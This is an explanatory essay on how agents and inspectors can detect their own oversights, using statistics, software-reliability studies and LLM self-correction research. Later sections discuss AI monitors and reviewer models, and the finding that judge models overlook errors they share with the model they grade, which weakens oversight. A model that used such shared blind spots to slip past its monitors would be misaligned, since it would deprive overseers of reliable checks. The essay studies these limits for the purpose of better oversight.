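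Halpern and the logician Leandro Rêgo set out to model an agent with this kind of modesty. According to Schipper, their 2009 logic could represent an agent that knows it is unaware of something, but not one that is unsure whether it has thought of everything. The second case is probably more common. For example, an inspector with a list of twenty faults may be unsure whether the list is complete.

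They fixed this in 2013 by combining the two earlier remedies. Each agent has a list of the sentences it is aware of, as in Fagin and Halpern's model, and different states can have different vocabularies, as in the lattice model. The inspector can then consider one state whose language contains only her twenty faults and another whose language contains a twenty-first. Her list is the same in both states, but it is complete only in the first. The extra words serve roughly as labels for things she might be unaware of, though she doesn't know what they mean. In 2014, Walker proposed a simpler version that adds ready-made statements such as "this agent is aware of everything". It covers many cases but can't express how many things an agent is missing.

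These logics show that the belief is consistent, but they don't give the inspector a reason to hold it or a way to decide how strongly to hold it. Colleagues may have surprised her with new faults several times before, which is some evidence that more remain. Estimating what an agent still hasn't seen is a separate problem.

The belief can also affect how cautiously she acts. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes a model by Kochov in which an agent knows that its picture of the world may be incomplete. The agent uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and revises the set as the picture becomes more precise. For example, the inspector might put the chance that a machine will fail between 2% and 6%, because she isn't sure she has thought of all the ways it can fail.

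### Revising probabilities after a discovery

Once somebody tells the inspector that valves can leak, she has to fit leaks into her beliefs. Bayesian updating, the usual rule for changing probabilities, can't do this because it only removes possibilities that new evidence has ruled out and rescales the rest. It can't add a possibility or raise a probability from zero.

Karni and Vierø propose a rule for growing awareness. They define each state by the consequence every action would have, so two actions and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number to nine. One of their historical examples of a new consequence is syphilis, which Europeans first encountered after voyages to the New World. Discovering a third action instead splits each of the four states in two, which makes eight. Their example of a new action is the first artificial nuclear chain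 reaction, which offered a new way to produce electricity and explosions, both of which people already knew about.

People can also discover a connection between an action and a consequence when they already knew about both. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about bowls of water and yellow fever, but did not realise that one could lead to the other. Karni and Vierø treat the link as a possibility the doctors could conceive of but gave a probability of zero.

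Their rule is the same in all three cases: the old possibilities keep their probabilities relative to one another. If π(s) is the probability of state s before the discovery and π′(s) its probability afterwards, then for any two of the old states s and t that the agent had thought possible,

π′(s) / π′(t) = π(s) / π(t).

When a new action splits the old states, the rule applies to the groups of new states that replace them.

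Suppose the inspector finds a puddle and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is condensation, a 30% chance that it is spilled coolant and a 10% chance that it came through the roof. A colleague then mentions that valves can leak, and the inspector gives a leaking valve a 20% chance of being the source. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, she lowers the other three probabilities proportionally, to 48%, 24% and 8%, so condensation is still twice as likely as coolant. If she later checks the valve and finds it sound, ordinary Bayesian updating takes her back to 60%, 30% and 10%. This is why Karni and Vierø call their rule "reverse Bayesianism".

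The rule doesn't determine the 20% she gave the valve. She could have chosen 1% or 70%, and the old possibilities would have kept their proportions either way. But at 1% she might mop the floor and move on, while at 70% she should shut the valve. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that Bayesian theory has the same one, since it doesn't specify an agent's starting probabilities. That is a fair answer to a Bayesian critic, but it helps the inspector less, because she needs a new starting probability each time somebody surprises her.

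A catch-all like the one described earlier would help a little. If she had given 5% to "some other cause" from the start, she could divide that 5% between the valve and whatever she still hasn't thought of, and leave the other probabilities unchanged. But 5% might be far too small.

A more serious objection is that a discovery can change how an agent should interpret its old evidence. The inspector may have thought condensation likely because she had often seen damp joints on these machines. Now that she knows valves can leak, she should suspect that some of those joints were leaking. Condensation should then lose a larger share of its probability than coolant does, so keeping the two at a ratio of two to one would be a mistake. Karni and Vierø could answer that she should apply their rule first and then reconsider the damp joints. But then the rule would hold only until she considers whether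 leaks explain the damp joints.

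## How an agent can test itself for oversights

An inspector may suspect that there are faults she has never thought of, but she can't tell from that suspicion how many there are or where to look. To find evidence, she can compare her predictions with what happens, make random checks, estimate from her log how much she has yet to see, or recheck her work. Each method can reveal some blind spots but misses others.

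### Unexplained errors

An agent that has left out a cause will often make bad predictions about whatever that cause affects. Suppose the inspector expects two motor failures a year, and one year there are seven. If failures are independent and the true average is still two, the chance of seven or more in a year is only about 1 in 220, so something has probably changed. She can notice this even if she has never thought of a leaking valve, and then look for what the failed motors have in common, such as standing under a valve.

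A smaller cause takes longer to show up. If leaks add one failure a year, no single year looks odd, since 32% of years would have three or more failures even without leaks. Over twenty years, sixty or more failures instead of the expected forty would have about a 1 in 500 chance without leaks. Interrupts won't add up such small errors, so she has to keep the total herself. She also has to decide how unlikely an error must be before she investigates. If she compares twenty readings a day with her predictions, and investigates every error large enough that chance would produce it only one time in a hundred, she will have a false alarm about every five days.

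The method works only if the omitted cause affects something the agent records. If leaks ruin boxes in a basement where nobody counts them, no prediction fails. The method also works badly for a cause that has always been present. If leaks were already destroying one motor a year when the inspector learned to expect two failures a year, her forecast includes their effect, so she will predict the failures correctly and never learn that half of them were preventable.

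A surprised agent may also settle for a cause it already knows. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an informal trial in which a language model wrote haiku on the wrong topics because researchers had altered its internal activity (activation steering). The researchers showed the failures to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking, and asked whether somebody had modified the model or it was just undertrained. When each wrong topic was next to the right one on a list, all three blamed an ordinary engineering fault. When the wrong topics followed no pattern, all three called the defect deliberate. Claude then considered steering a strong candidate, but Gemini and ChatGPT still preferred explanations involving the model's training or data. The trial illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it happens.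 At least two of the three models knew about steering, so an agent that didn't would probably do worse.

An agent that finds an omission still has to work out whether it changes the best action. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thirteen AI models. In each problem, a model chose among computer system designs using a simulator in which the researchers had altered one calculation. The problems came in pairs. The altered simulator ranked the same design first in both, but a reference simulator ranked that design first in only one. A flaw can leave the ranking intact because an error that adds the same amount to every design's prediction doesn't change their order. About a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, sometimes rejected the right design after finding a flaw that didn't affect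 the choice. An omission that leaves the best action unchanged is not goal-relevant, so an agent that changes its plan after every failed prediction will abandon some good plans.

### Random checks and the rule of three

An agent in a learning trap avoids the evidence against its belief, so it may never be surprised. With random checks, the agent lets chance decide what to look at, instead of its own view of what is relevant. If an ignored event is present in a share p of cases, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

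(1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 1% and n is 300, this comes to 4.9%, so the agent has a 95% chance of meeting the event at least once.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the event's rate when the checks find nothing. The limit is the rate at which n checks would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

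p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 random checks without a leak, the inspector can be 95% confident that leaks occur in less than about 1% of cases. With 30 checks, the rule gives 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that researchers may want a confidence level other than 95%, especially in small early trials. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

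The rule is common in drug safety. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they also needed a comparison group to tell whether the drug was causing more.

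The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. If a side effect affects one patient in a million, a trial of 100 patients will almost certainly find no cases, and the rule will give a limit of 3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators' guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in any trial, which can make them look more common than they are.

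The rule also assumes that a check would reveal the event if it were there. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If each check detects the event with probability q, the limit becomes 3/(qn). After 300 checks without finding a leak, an inspector who notices only half of the leaks in front of her can put the rate below 2%, rather than 1%. If she has no idea that valves can leak, q may be zero, and then no number of checks gives her a limit. She could photograph the valves during her checks, then look for leaks in the photographs once somebody tells her that valves can leak.

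Reports that people volunteer are not random checks. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city in which nobody has reported a burglary, and argues that the lack of reports is more informative if 99% of residents have answered than if 10% have. If burglary victims are less willing to answer, even a large number of answers could mislead.

### How many checks to make

Checks take time away from things the agent has good reason to watch, so it has to decide how many are worth making. Suppose T cases lie ahead, and the agent checks a random share ε of them at a cost of c each. Let π be the chance that there is a hidden fault, and L the loss each time the fault occurs unnoticed. A check catches each occurrence with probability ε, so the fault occurs about 1/ε times before the agent discovers it. If T is large enough for a discovery to be likely, the total expected cost is about

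cεT + πL/ε,

which is lowest when

ε = √(πL / (cT)).

With 10,000 cases ahead, a cost of 1 per check, a loss of 100 per occurrence and a 10% chance that there is a hidden fault, the agent should check about 3.2% of cases. The formula doesn't include the fault's frequency, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but occurs less often in the meantime. The frequency does affect whether checking is worthwhile. If the fault would affect 1% of cases, checking reduces the expected cost from 1,000 to about 620. If it would affect one case in 1,000, ignoring it costs 100 on average, while the checks alone cost 316.

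An agent can't easily estimate π or L for a fault it has never thought of, so it may be more practical to start from the highest rate of unknown faults it could tolerate. If the inspector would accept an unknown fault in one case in 200, she needs 600 checks without finding one, or about 2.4 every working day for a year. She would have to start again if the factory bought new machines.

Random checks are a poor way to find very rare events. If a valve leaks on one day in thirty years, an inspector would need about 33,000 daily checks for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take ninety years. She would do better to look for something that lasts longer than the leak, such as rust.

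### Estimating the unseen from the log

The rule of three applies when the checks have found nothing. When an agent has already found many types of fault, its records also contain information about the types it hasn't found. Suppose the inspector has logged 200 faults, and 12 of them are of types that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next logged fault will be of a new type is

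N₁/n = 12/200 = 6%,

where N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once and n is the number of faults. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s.

The method works because the next fault relates to the 200 in the log in almost the same way as a randomly chosen logged fault relates to the other 199. The chosen fault would be new to someone who had seen only those 199 if its type appears once in the log, which is true of 12 of the 200 faults. The next fault should therefore be of a new type about 6% of the time.

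The algebra shows how close the two cases are. If type j makes up a share p_j of all faults, the log contains no fault of that type with probability (1 − p_j)ⁿ. The chance that the next fault is new is therefore, on average,

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ,

while the average value of N₁/n is

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ⁻¹.

On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point for this log. Random error is a bigger problem. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the expected squared error can be as large as about 0.62/n, so the typical error with 200 faults can be up to 5.6 percentage points. The error should be smaller in a log with few rare types, but the 6% is still a rough figure.

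The argument assumes that faults occur independently and that their rates stay the same. If one storm causes three faults of an otherwise unknown type, that type doesn't count towards N₁, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also depends on how the inspector sorts faults into types. If she records water damage as "motor failure", she counts a new kind of fault as an old one. If she uses only two labels, "motor" and "other", and each appears more than once, the estimate is zero.

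The most important limitation is that the estimate applies only to the next *logged* fault. Suppose one real fault in five is a leak and the inspector never notices leaks. No leak enters the log, so none of the 12 types that appear once is a leak, and the estimate would still be 6% if leaks were ten times as common. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery through AI, makes a similar point about AI systems that generate ideas. The estimate covers only what the current system might produce next, and because some of the new ideas may be invalid, it gives only an upper limit for new valid ones.

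The estimate can still help an agent decide where to look next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses it to choose among sources by how likely each is to produce something new. If the night shift has logged only 50 faults and ten are of types seen once, the estimated chance that its next fault will be of a new type is 20%. The inspector should expect to learn more from another night's log than from another day's.

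Software testers have a similar problem, and *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for new species. For example, if five of 10,000 random inputs each triggered a behaviour that no other input did, the next random input has about a 0.05% chance of triggering a new one. A tester could stop when this chance is low enough. But if the tester records only crashes, the estimate doesn't account for wrong answers that the program returns without crashing.

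Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data to estimate how much the data is missing. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) examines how many theorems a model can state, including those it hasn't yet stated, since a fixed set of exam questions can't reveal them all. It cautions that the Good–Turing estimate can vary widely between samples.

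### Going over one's own work

An agent can also recheck its work. If the inspector misses 30% of leaks on each round, for unrelated reasons each time, two rounds together will miss only 9%. But if she always misses the same 30%, a second round won't help.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied whether language models notice errors in their own answers. He put the same error in one of two places. Either the user's message contained it, or Tsui inserted it into the model's own answer and let the model continue. If A_user and A_own are the shares of cases in which the model then reached the correct answer, the "self-correction blind spot" is

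1 − A_own / A_user.

A model scores 100% if it corrects its users' errors but never its own. The average across fourteen open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 maths word problems with errors that another AI model wrote, and 448 harder maths problems with real errors that language models made. He also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own answer.

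| Test | Error in the model's own answer | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% correct | 96% correct | 91% correct |
| Maths word problems | 18% correct | 80% correct | 88% correct |
| Harder maths problems | 20% correct | 50% correct | 62% correct |

On average, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually could correct the error but didn't. Tsui thinks the cause is their training data. In several common training sets for chat models, more than half of the examples contain no correcting word such as "wait" or "however". When he trained one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

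The two conditions differ in more than whose error it was. A user's wrong answer calls for a reply, whereas a model that has already written "The answer is 3" can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that he couldn't separate the role from the position in the conversation. The 64.5% also doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own errors in ordinary use, because Tsui chose the errors. When he took errors that three small models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise most of the rest, whatever the source.

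In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked the model to audit its reasoning in every condition, then repeated a wrong claim from that reasoning in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and subject, at least one of these placements significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. With Qwen2.5-72B on maths problems, the rate rose from 17% to 70% when the claim was repeated in stored memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely raised the rate, and warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors reduced it to 3%.

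Each combination used only 30 problems, which the researchers had selected because the model didn't correct itself on them unprompted. Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the error. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and moving the claim didn't significantly change how many final answers were right. The method is therefore better at getting models to name errors than at improving their answers, and somebody has to know which claim is wrong before moving it.

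### What newer models gain from a second look

Reviewing a decision can also introduce errors. Hwang and colleagues asked each of their thirteen models to review its choice of design and name any important flaw in the simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices but changed 10 right ones to wrong ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 right ones to wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra started with better choices and improved mainly by returning to sound recommendations it had rejected.

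Some of the gain probably came from new information rather than from reconsidering what the model had already seen. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the altered part of the simulator's code in 4% of its first attempts, but in 80% of conversations by the end of the review. Hwang and colleagues didn't compare the review with a fresh second attempt, so it's unclear whether reviewing was the best use of the extra effort.

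How much an agent gains from reviewing its own work also depends on how carefully it worked the first time. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own code helped OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, but not Claude Opus 4.7. The paper suggests that Claude had already caught most of what a review could find. Similarly, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that the most accurate of three models corrected only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% and 29.1% for the others, perhaps because its remaining errors were harder. The model that corrected 29.1% of its errors detected only 10.1% of them, so it presumably solved some problems again and got them right without noticing what had gone wrong.

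An agent may review its work better if it forgets how it produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewed its work better in a new session, where it saw only the finished product, than by reviewing it twice in the original session. A new session removes the reasoning that led to an error, but it doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

Outside evidence can fill some of those gaps if the agent acts on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the web links they cite work. After corrections, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, which kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool wouldn't detect when a working link leads to a page that doesn't support the claim.

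### Can an agent inspect itself completely?

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, a 2024 paper in *Entropy*, argues that no finite physical system can fully observe itself. The paper treats an observation as a physical process that turns raw input into a meaningful measurement, as a ruler does with length. A process that reads m bits of input generally needs more than m two-state parts, so it reads too few bits to count its own parts.

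From this, the paper concludes that a system can't use such a process to determine the process's own size or what it would do with every possible input. The same holds for the system's other processes. Adding a component to monitor the rest doesn't solve the problem, because the new component can monitor the others only to a limited extent and can't fully monitor itself either. Whatever model the system builds, the system can receive inputs that the model doesn't predict.

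The proof assumes that the system is finite, is distinct from its surroundings, and learns about them only through the boundary between the two. For ordinary machines, the paper says that the result also follows from Moore's earlier theorem that no finite series of tests can determine everything a machine would do if the observer can't open it. For example, an inspector who has tested an alarm a thousand times can't rule out that it will fail the next time.

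Reading the machine's program isn't a complete solution either. The paper cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out what every program does from its code. But somebody may still prove that a particular program always rings the alarm when the floor is wet.

These limits apply to complete self-knowledge, and a useful check needs much less. The paper accepts that systems can have rough models of themselves, and that one component can detect a change in another's behaviour without being able to determine the cause. It also claims that systems can't, in general, test their self-models empirically. This is too strong if it means that no prediction about oneself can be shown to be wrong. If the inspector believes she notices nine leaks out of ten, and the plumber's records show that she noticed three, she learns that she was wrong. The paper does allow systems to learn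 about themselves under supervision from their environment, which may cover this case.

Similar tests are possible for AI models. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) compares models' predictions about their own behaviour with samples of that behaviour. In one example, the correct answer to a word problem is 623 pounds, but an added note understates one of the weights by a pound. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten samples, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. If GPT-5.5 had predicted that it would ignore the note, those ten samples would have shown that the prediction was wrong for this problem, without a complete account of how the model works.

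An agent can also use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on its own error rate. The inspector could pick 300 of her past inspections at random and compare them with the plumber's records. If she finds no missed leaks, she can be 95% confident that she misses leaks in fewer than about 1% of inspections, not counting any that the plumber also missed.

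## How a second observer can find what the first missed

The plumber's records can reveal leaks that the inspector missed, but only those the plumber found. If two people search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. The estimate is less accurate, and the second search adds less, if the two people tend to miss the same things.

### Estimating what neither reviewer found

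Suppose two inspectors check the same factory without talking to each other. The first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second inspector found 10 of the first one's 20 faults, so she seems to find about half of the faults there are. If her 15 are half of the total, the factory has 30. In general, if the inspectors find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, the estimated total is

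n₁ · n₂ / m.

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain.

Biologists call this method capture–recapture because they use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the items on the first inspector's list count as marked.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If the inspectors had 12 faults in common, the estimated total would be 25, with 2 still to find. With 8 in common, it would be 37.5, with 10 or 11 still to find. Someone also has to decide whether two entries describe the same fault. If one inspector writes "motor failure" and the other writes "leaking valve", they may mean the same fault, and counting it as two would make the estimate too high.

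Software engineers have applied the method to inspections in which several people separately read the same design or code and list its defects. If the estimated number of remaining defects is high, the team can inspect the document again before building on it.

### When both reviewers miss the same faults

The method assumes that the second inspector is no more likely to find a fault because the first one found it. This fails if some faults are easier than others. Suppose there are 60 faults, and each inspector has a 60% chance of finding each of 30 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. On average, each finds 19.5 faults, and they have

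30 × 0.6² + 30 × 0.05² ≈ 10.9

in common. The estimated total is therefore about 35. The inspectors have found 28 faults and think that seven remain, when 32 do. If they had no chance at all of finding the hard faults, the estimate would be 30, which is exactly the number of easy ones. Like the Good–Turing estimate, this one covers only what the observers are able to find.

To see what drives the error, let a and b be the two inspectors' chances of finding a particular fault, and let N be the true number of faults. The estimate will be close to

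N / (1 + Cov(a, b) / (ā · b̄)),

where ā and b̄ are the averages over all the faults. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the faults that are easy for one inspector are also easy for the other. In the example, the whole divisor is 1.72, and 60 divided by 1.72 is 35.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half of the 60 faults are electrical and half are mechanical. The first inspector finds 60% of the electrical faults and 5% of the mechanical ones, and the second does the reverse. Each finds 19.5 faults, but they have only 1.8 in common, so the estimated total rises to about 211. Together they find 37 different faults, nine more than the pair who both missed the hard ones. Inspectors with different strengths therefore find more faults between them, but their overlap gives a worse estimate of how many remain.

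Adding inspectors improves the estimate up to a point. Four inspectors like the original pair would find about 35 of the 60 faults, and about ten of those would be on only one list. When many faults appear on only one list, it suggests that all the inspectors missed others. A standard correction, the jackknife, adds three-quarters of the ten to the 35. The resulting estimate of 42 is still far too low. In 2000, Briand and colleagues compared several methods on software inspections and recommended the jackknife. They also found that no method was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low.

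### Planted test items

An overseer can measure an observer's miss rate by planting items and counting how many the observer finds. Airports do this with a system called threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells her the picture was artificial. If she catches 80 out of 100, her miss rate for planted threats is about 20%, and probably between 13% and 29%.

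The miss rate can also help estimate the total number of real items. If an inspector finds 80% of the planted faults and 40 real ones, there are probably about 50 real ones. But this works only if the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the manager plants only easy faults in the factory with 60 real faults, the inspector finds 60% of the planted ones. Dividing the 19.5 real faults she finds by 0.6 gives 32.5, which is further from 60 than the 35 that the two inspectors got from their overlap.

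A more basic limit is that the manager can plant only the kinds of fault she has thought of. If it has never occurred to her that valves can leak, her tests won't include a leaking valve, and an inspector with the same blind spot can still get a perfect score. The manager could ask the plumber to choose some of the planted faults, or copy some from other factories' accident reports.

Planted items also change the observer's task. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a screener who sees an artificial gun every hour may find more real guns than one who almost never sees a gun. This is a good reason to plant them, but it also means the measured miss rate would be too low for a screener whose airport had stopped the tests. The rate would also be too low if the screener had learned to recognise the artificial pictures by some flaw in how the software inserts them.

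Many of the tests of AI models described earlier used planted items, including the emergencies in Shin's scan descriptions and the errors Tsui inserted into models' answers. These tests measure how often a model misses or ignores the planted items, but they provide little evidence about problems the researchers didn't think to plant.

### A second model as critic

Shin also tested whether a second model could catch what a narrow task had led the first to omit. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote reports on the nodule in 24 of the written cases and mentioned none of the emergencies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report, the original description of the scan, and an instruction to flag any critical finding the report left out. It flagged all 24 emergencies.

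A critic that always raised an alarm would have done equally well, so Shin also tested the actual critic on 24 matched cases with no emergency. It raised false alerts in three, or 12%. In one, it disputed the category and follow-up that the report gave a nodule. In the other two, it flagged the report for not mentioning that something was absent or stable. It did not invent an emergency in any of the three.

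With so few cases, the critic's true recovery rate could be as low as 88%, and its false-alert rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Emergencies would also be much rarer in practice than in the test. If one scan in a hundred showed an emergency, a thousand scans would produce ten real alerts and about 124 false ones. If twelve out of thirteen alerts are false, doctors may stop reading them carefully. Shin recognises this problem and recommends planning for it.

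The second model may also not have been necessary. The critic had a different developer and a different instruction from the first model, and the instruction alone may explain the whole result. GPT-4o mini had itself mentioned almost every emergency when told to report all significant findings, so running it a second time with an open instruction might have recovered the omissions just as well. Shin didn't test this.

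The task was also easy for a critic because the text it was given stated the emergency. If the description of the scan had left out the collapsed lung, the critic could not have caught it. A critic can do more damage when the right answer is less obvious. When GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed its own work on Hwang and colleagues' computer-design problems, it spoiled nearly as many good choices as it corrected bad ones. A different model might be a better reviewer, but its alerts would still need checking, because accepting them all could make decisions worse.

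### Learning from human corrections

An overseer can also watch an agent at work and step in when it makes a mistake. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way for an agent to use such corrections to learn where its blind spots are. The paper studies agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator and then work in a world with features the simulator lacked.

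For example, a driving agent might learn in a simulator with no ambulances. On a real road, it perceives an ambulance behind it as an ordinary car, so it doesn't pull over. A person in the passenger seat takes the wheel. The correction makes little sense to the agent, because the situation looks the same as many others in which it stayed in its lane and nobody objected. If one in twenty vehicles behind it is an ambulance, the person will intervene in only 5% of the situations that the agent perceives as "car behind".

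The method therefore treats each piece of feedback as noisy evidence. It combines the evidence from many visits to situations that look the same to the agent, estimates whether they contain a blind spot, and predicts which other situations do. The agent can then ask for help in those situations. It still can't distinguish an ambulance from a car, so in this example 19 out of 20 requests for help would be unnecessary.

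The researchers tested the method on two games, where it found blind spots better than simpler methods when feedback was limited. Corrections worked well because they applied directly to what the agent had done. Demonstrations, in which a person does the task while the agent compares her choices with its own, worked less consistently. A careful driver, for example, may never get into the kind of trouble the agent would, so her driving may not reveal how the agent would handle it. In other cases, demonstrations were enough for the agent to avoid dangerous situations altogether.

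This work predates agents built on large language models, and two games are a narrow test. But any method that relies on people's corrections will miss the mistakes they don't notice. If the passenger doesn't hear the siren either, she won't take the wheel, and her inaction will give the agent more evidence that staying in its lane was right.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tried to get independent checks by having several people write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, all the versions receive the same input and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, a given pair will fail together on only one input in a million.

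Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and did not allow them to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared their results with those of a program that had already passed several million.

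Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved both universities, so the shared failures were not due to students at one university having learned the same habits. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two would be expected if they had failed independently.

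Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in ordinary mathematics but not when the computer rounds numbers. Even the programmer with the most experience of this type of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

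The failures that Knight and Leveson counted also show how much a second or third program would still have helped:

| Failure | Observed, per million tests | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 | 702 |
| Two randomly chosen programs both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two of three randomly chosen programs fail | 37 | 1.1 |

On average, a second program was right on about 98% of the tests that the first one failed. Taking the majority answer of three programs would have cut failures to about a twentieth, but if the programs had failed independently, it would have cut them to less than a six-hundredth. Over half of the failures came from a single program, so the averages would be different for another group of programs.

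Failures can coincide even if the programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

When some inputs are harder than others, programs written separately will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Similarly, two inspectors will find more of the same faults when some faults are easier to find than others.

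Knight and Leveson noted that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it didn't show N-version programming to be useless. Some supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli argue more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail. By the rule of three, for instance, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years.

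Cost was long the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Whether the extra versions are worth having depends on how often those models make the same mistakes.

### Shared mistakes among language models

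Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, but the idea is the same if each model picks one answer.

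Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of questions right, and every question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on

0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 65%

of the questions. The second term covers the cases in which both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is 0.42. This has a large effect on how useful one would be as a check on the other. With unrelated mistakes, the second model would be right on 80% of the questions that the first got wrong. With a score of 0.42, it would be right on only about half of them, assuming that the two never choose different wrong answers to the same question.

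Goel and colleagues then had models judge each other's answers. One judge, from Google's Gemma 2 family, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Judges gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A judge could therefore overlook an error because it would have made the same one.

They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. One possible reason is that the models learn from much of the same text. Another comes from Knight and Leveson, who suggested that testing tends to remove the mistakes that only one program makes and leave the ones that many people make. Training may do something similar to language models. A less worrying possibility is that some of the shared "mistakes" are correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, since better models would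 tend to agree on those. The models in the study are old by late-2026 standards, so the trend may have changed.

In another test, a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers and gained most when their knowledge differed. This fits the example of the electrical and mechanical inspectors, who each found only a third of the faults but rarely the same ones. The study didn't find that similar models are useless to each other.

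### What makes a second observer different enough

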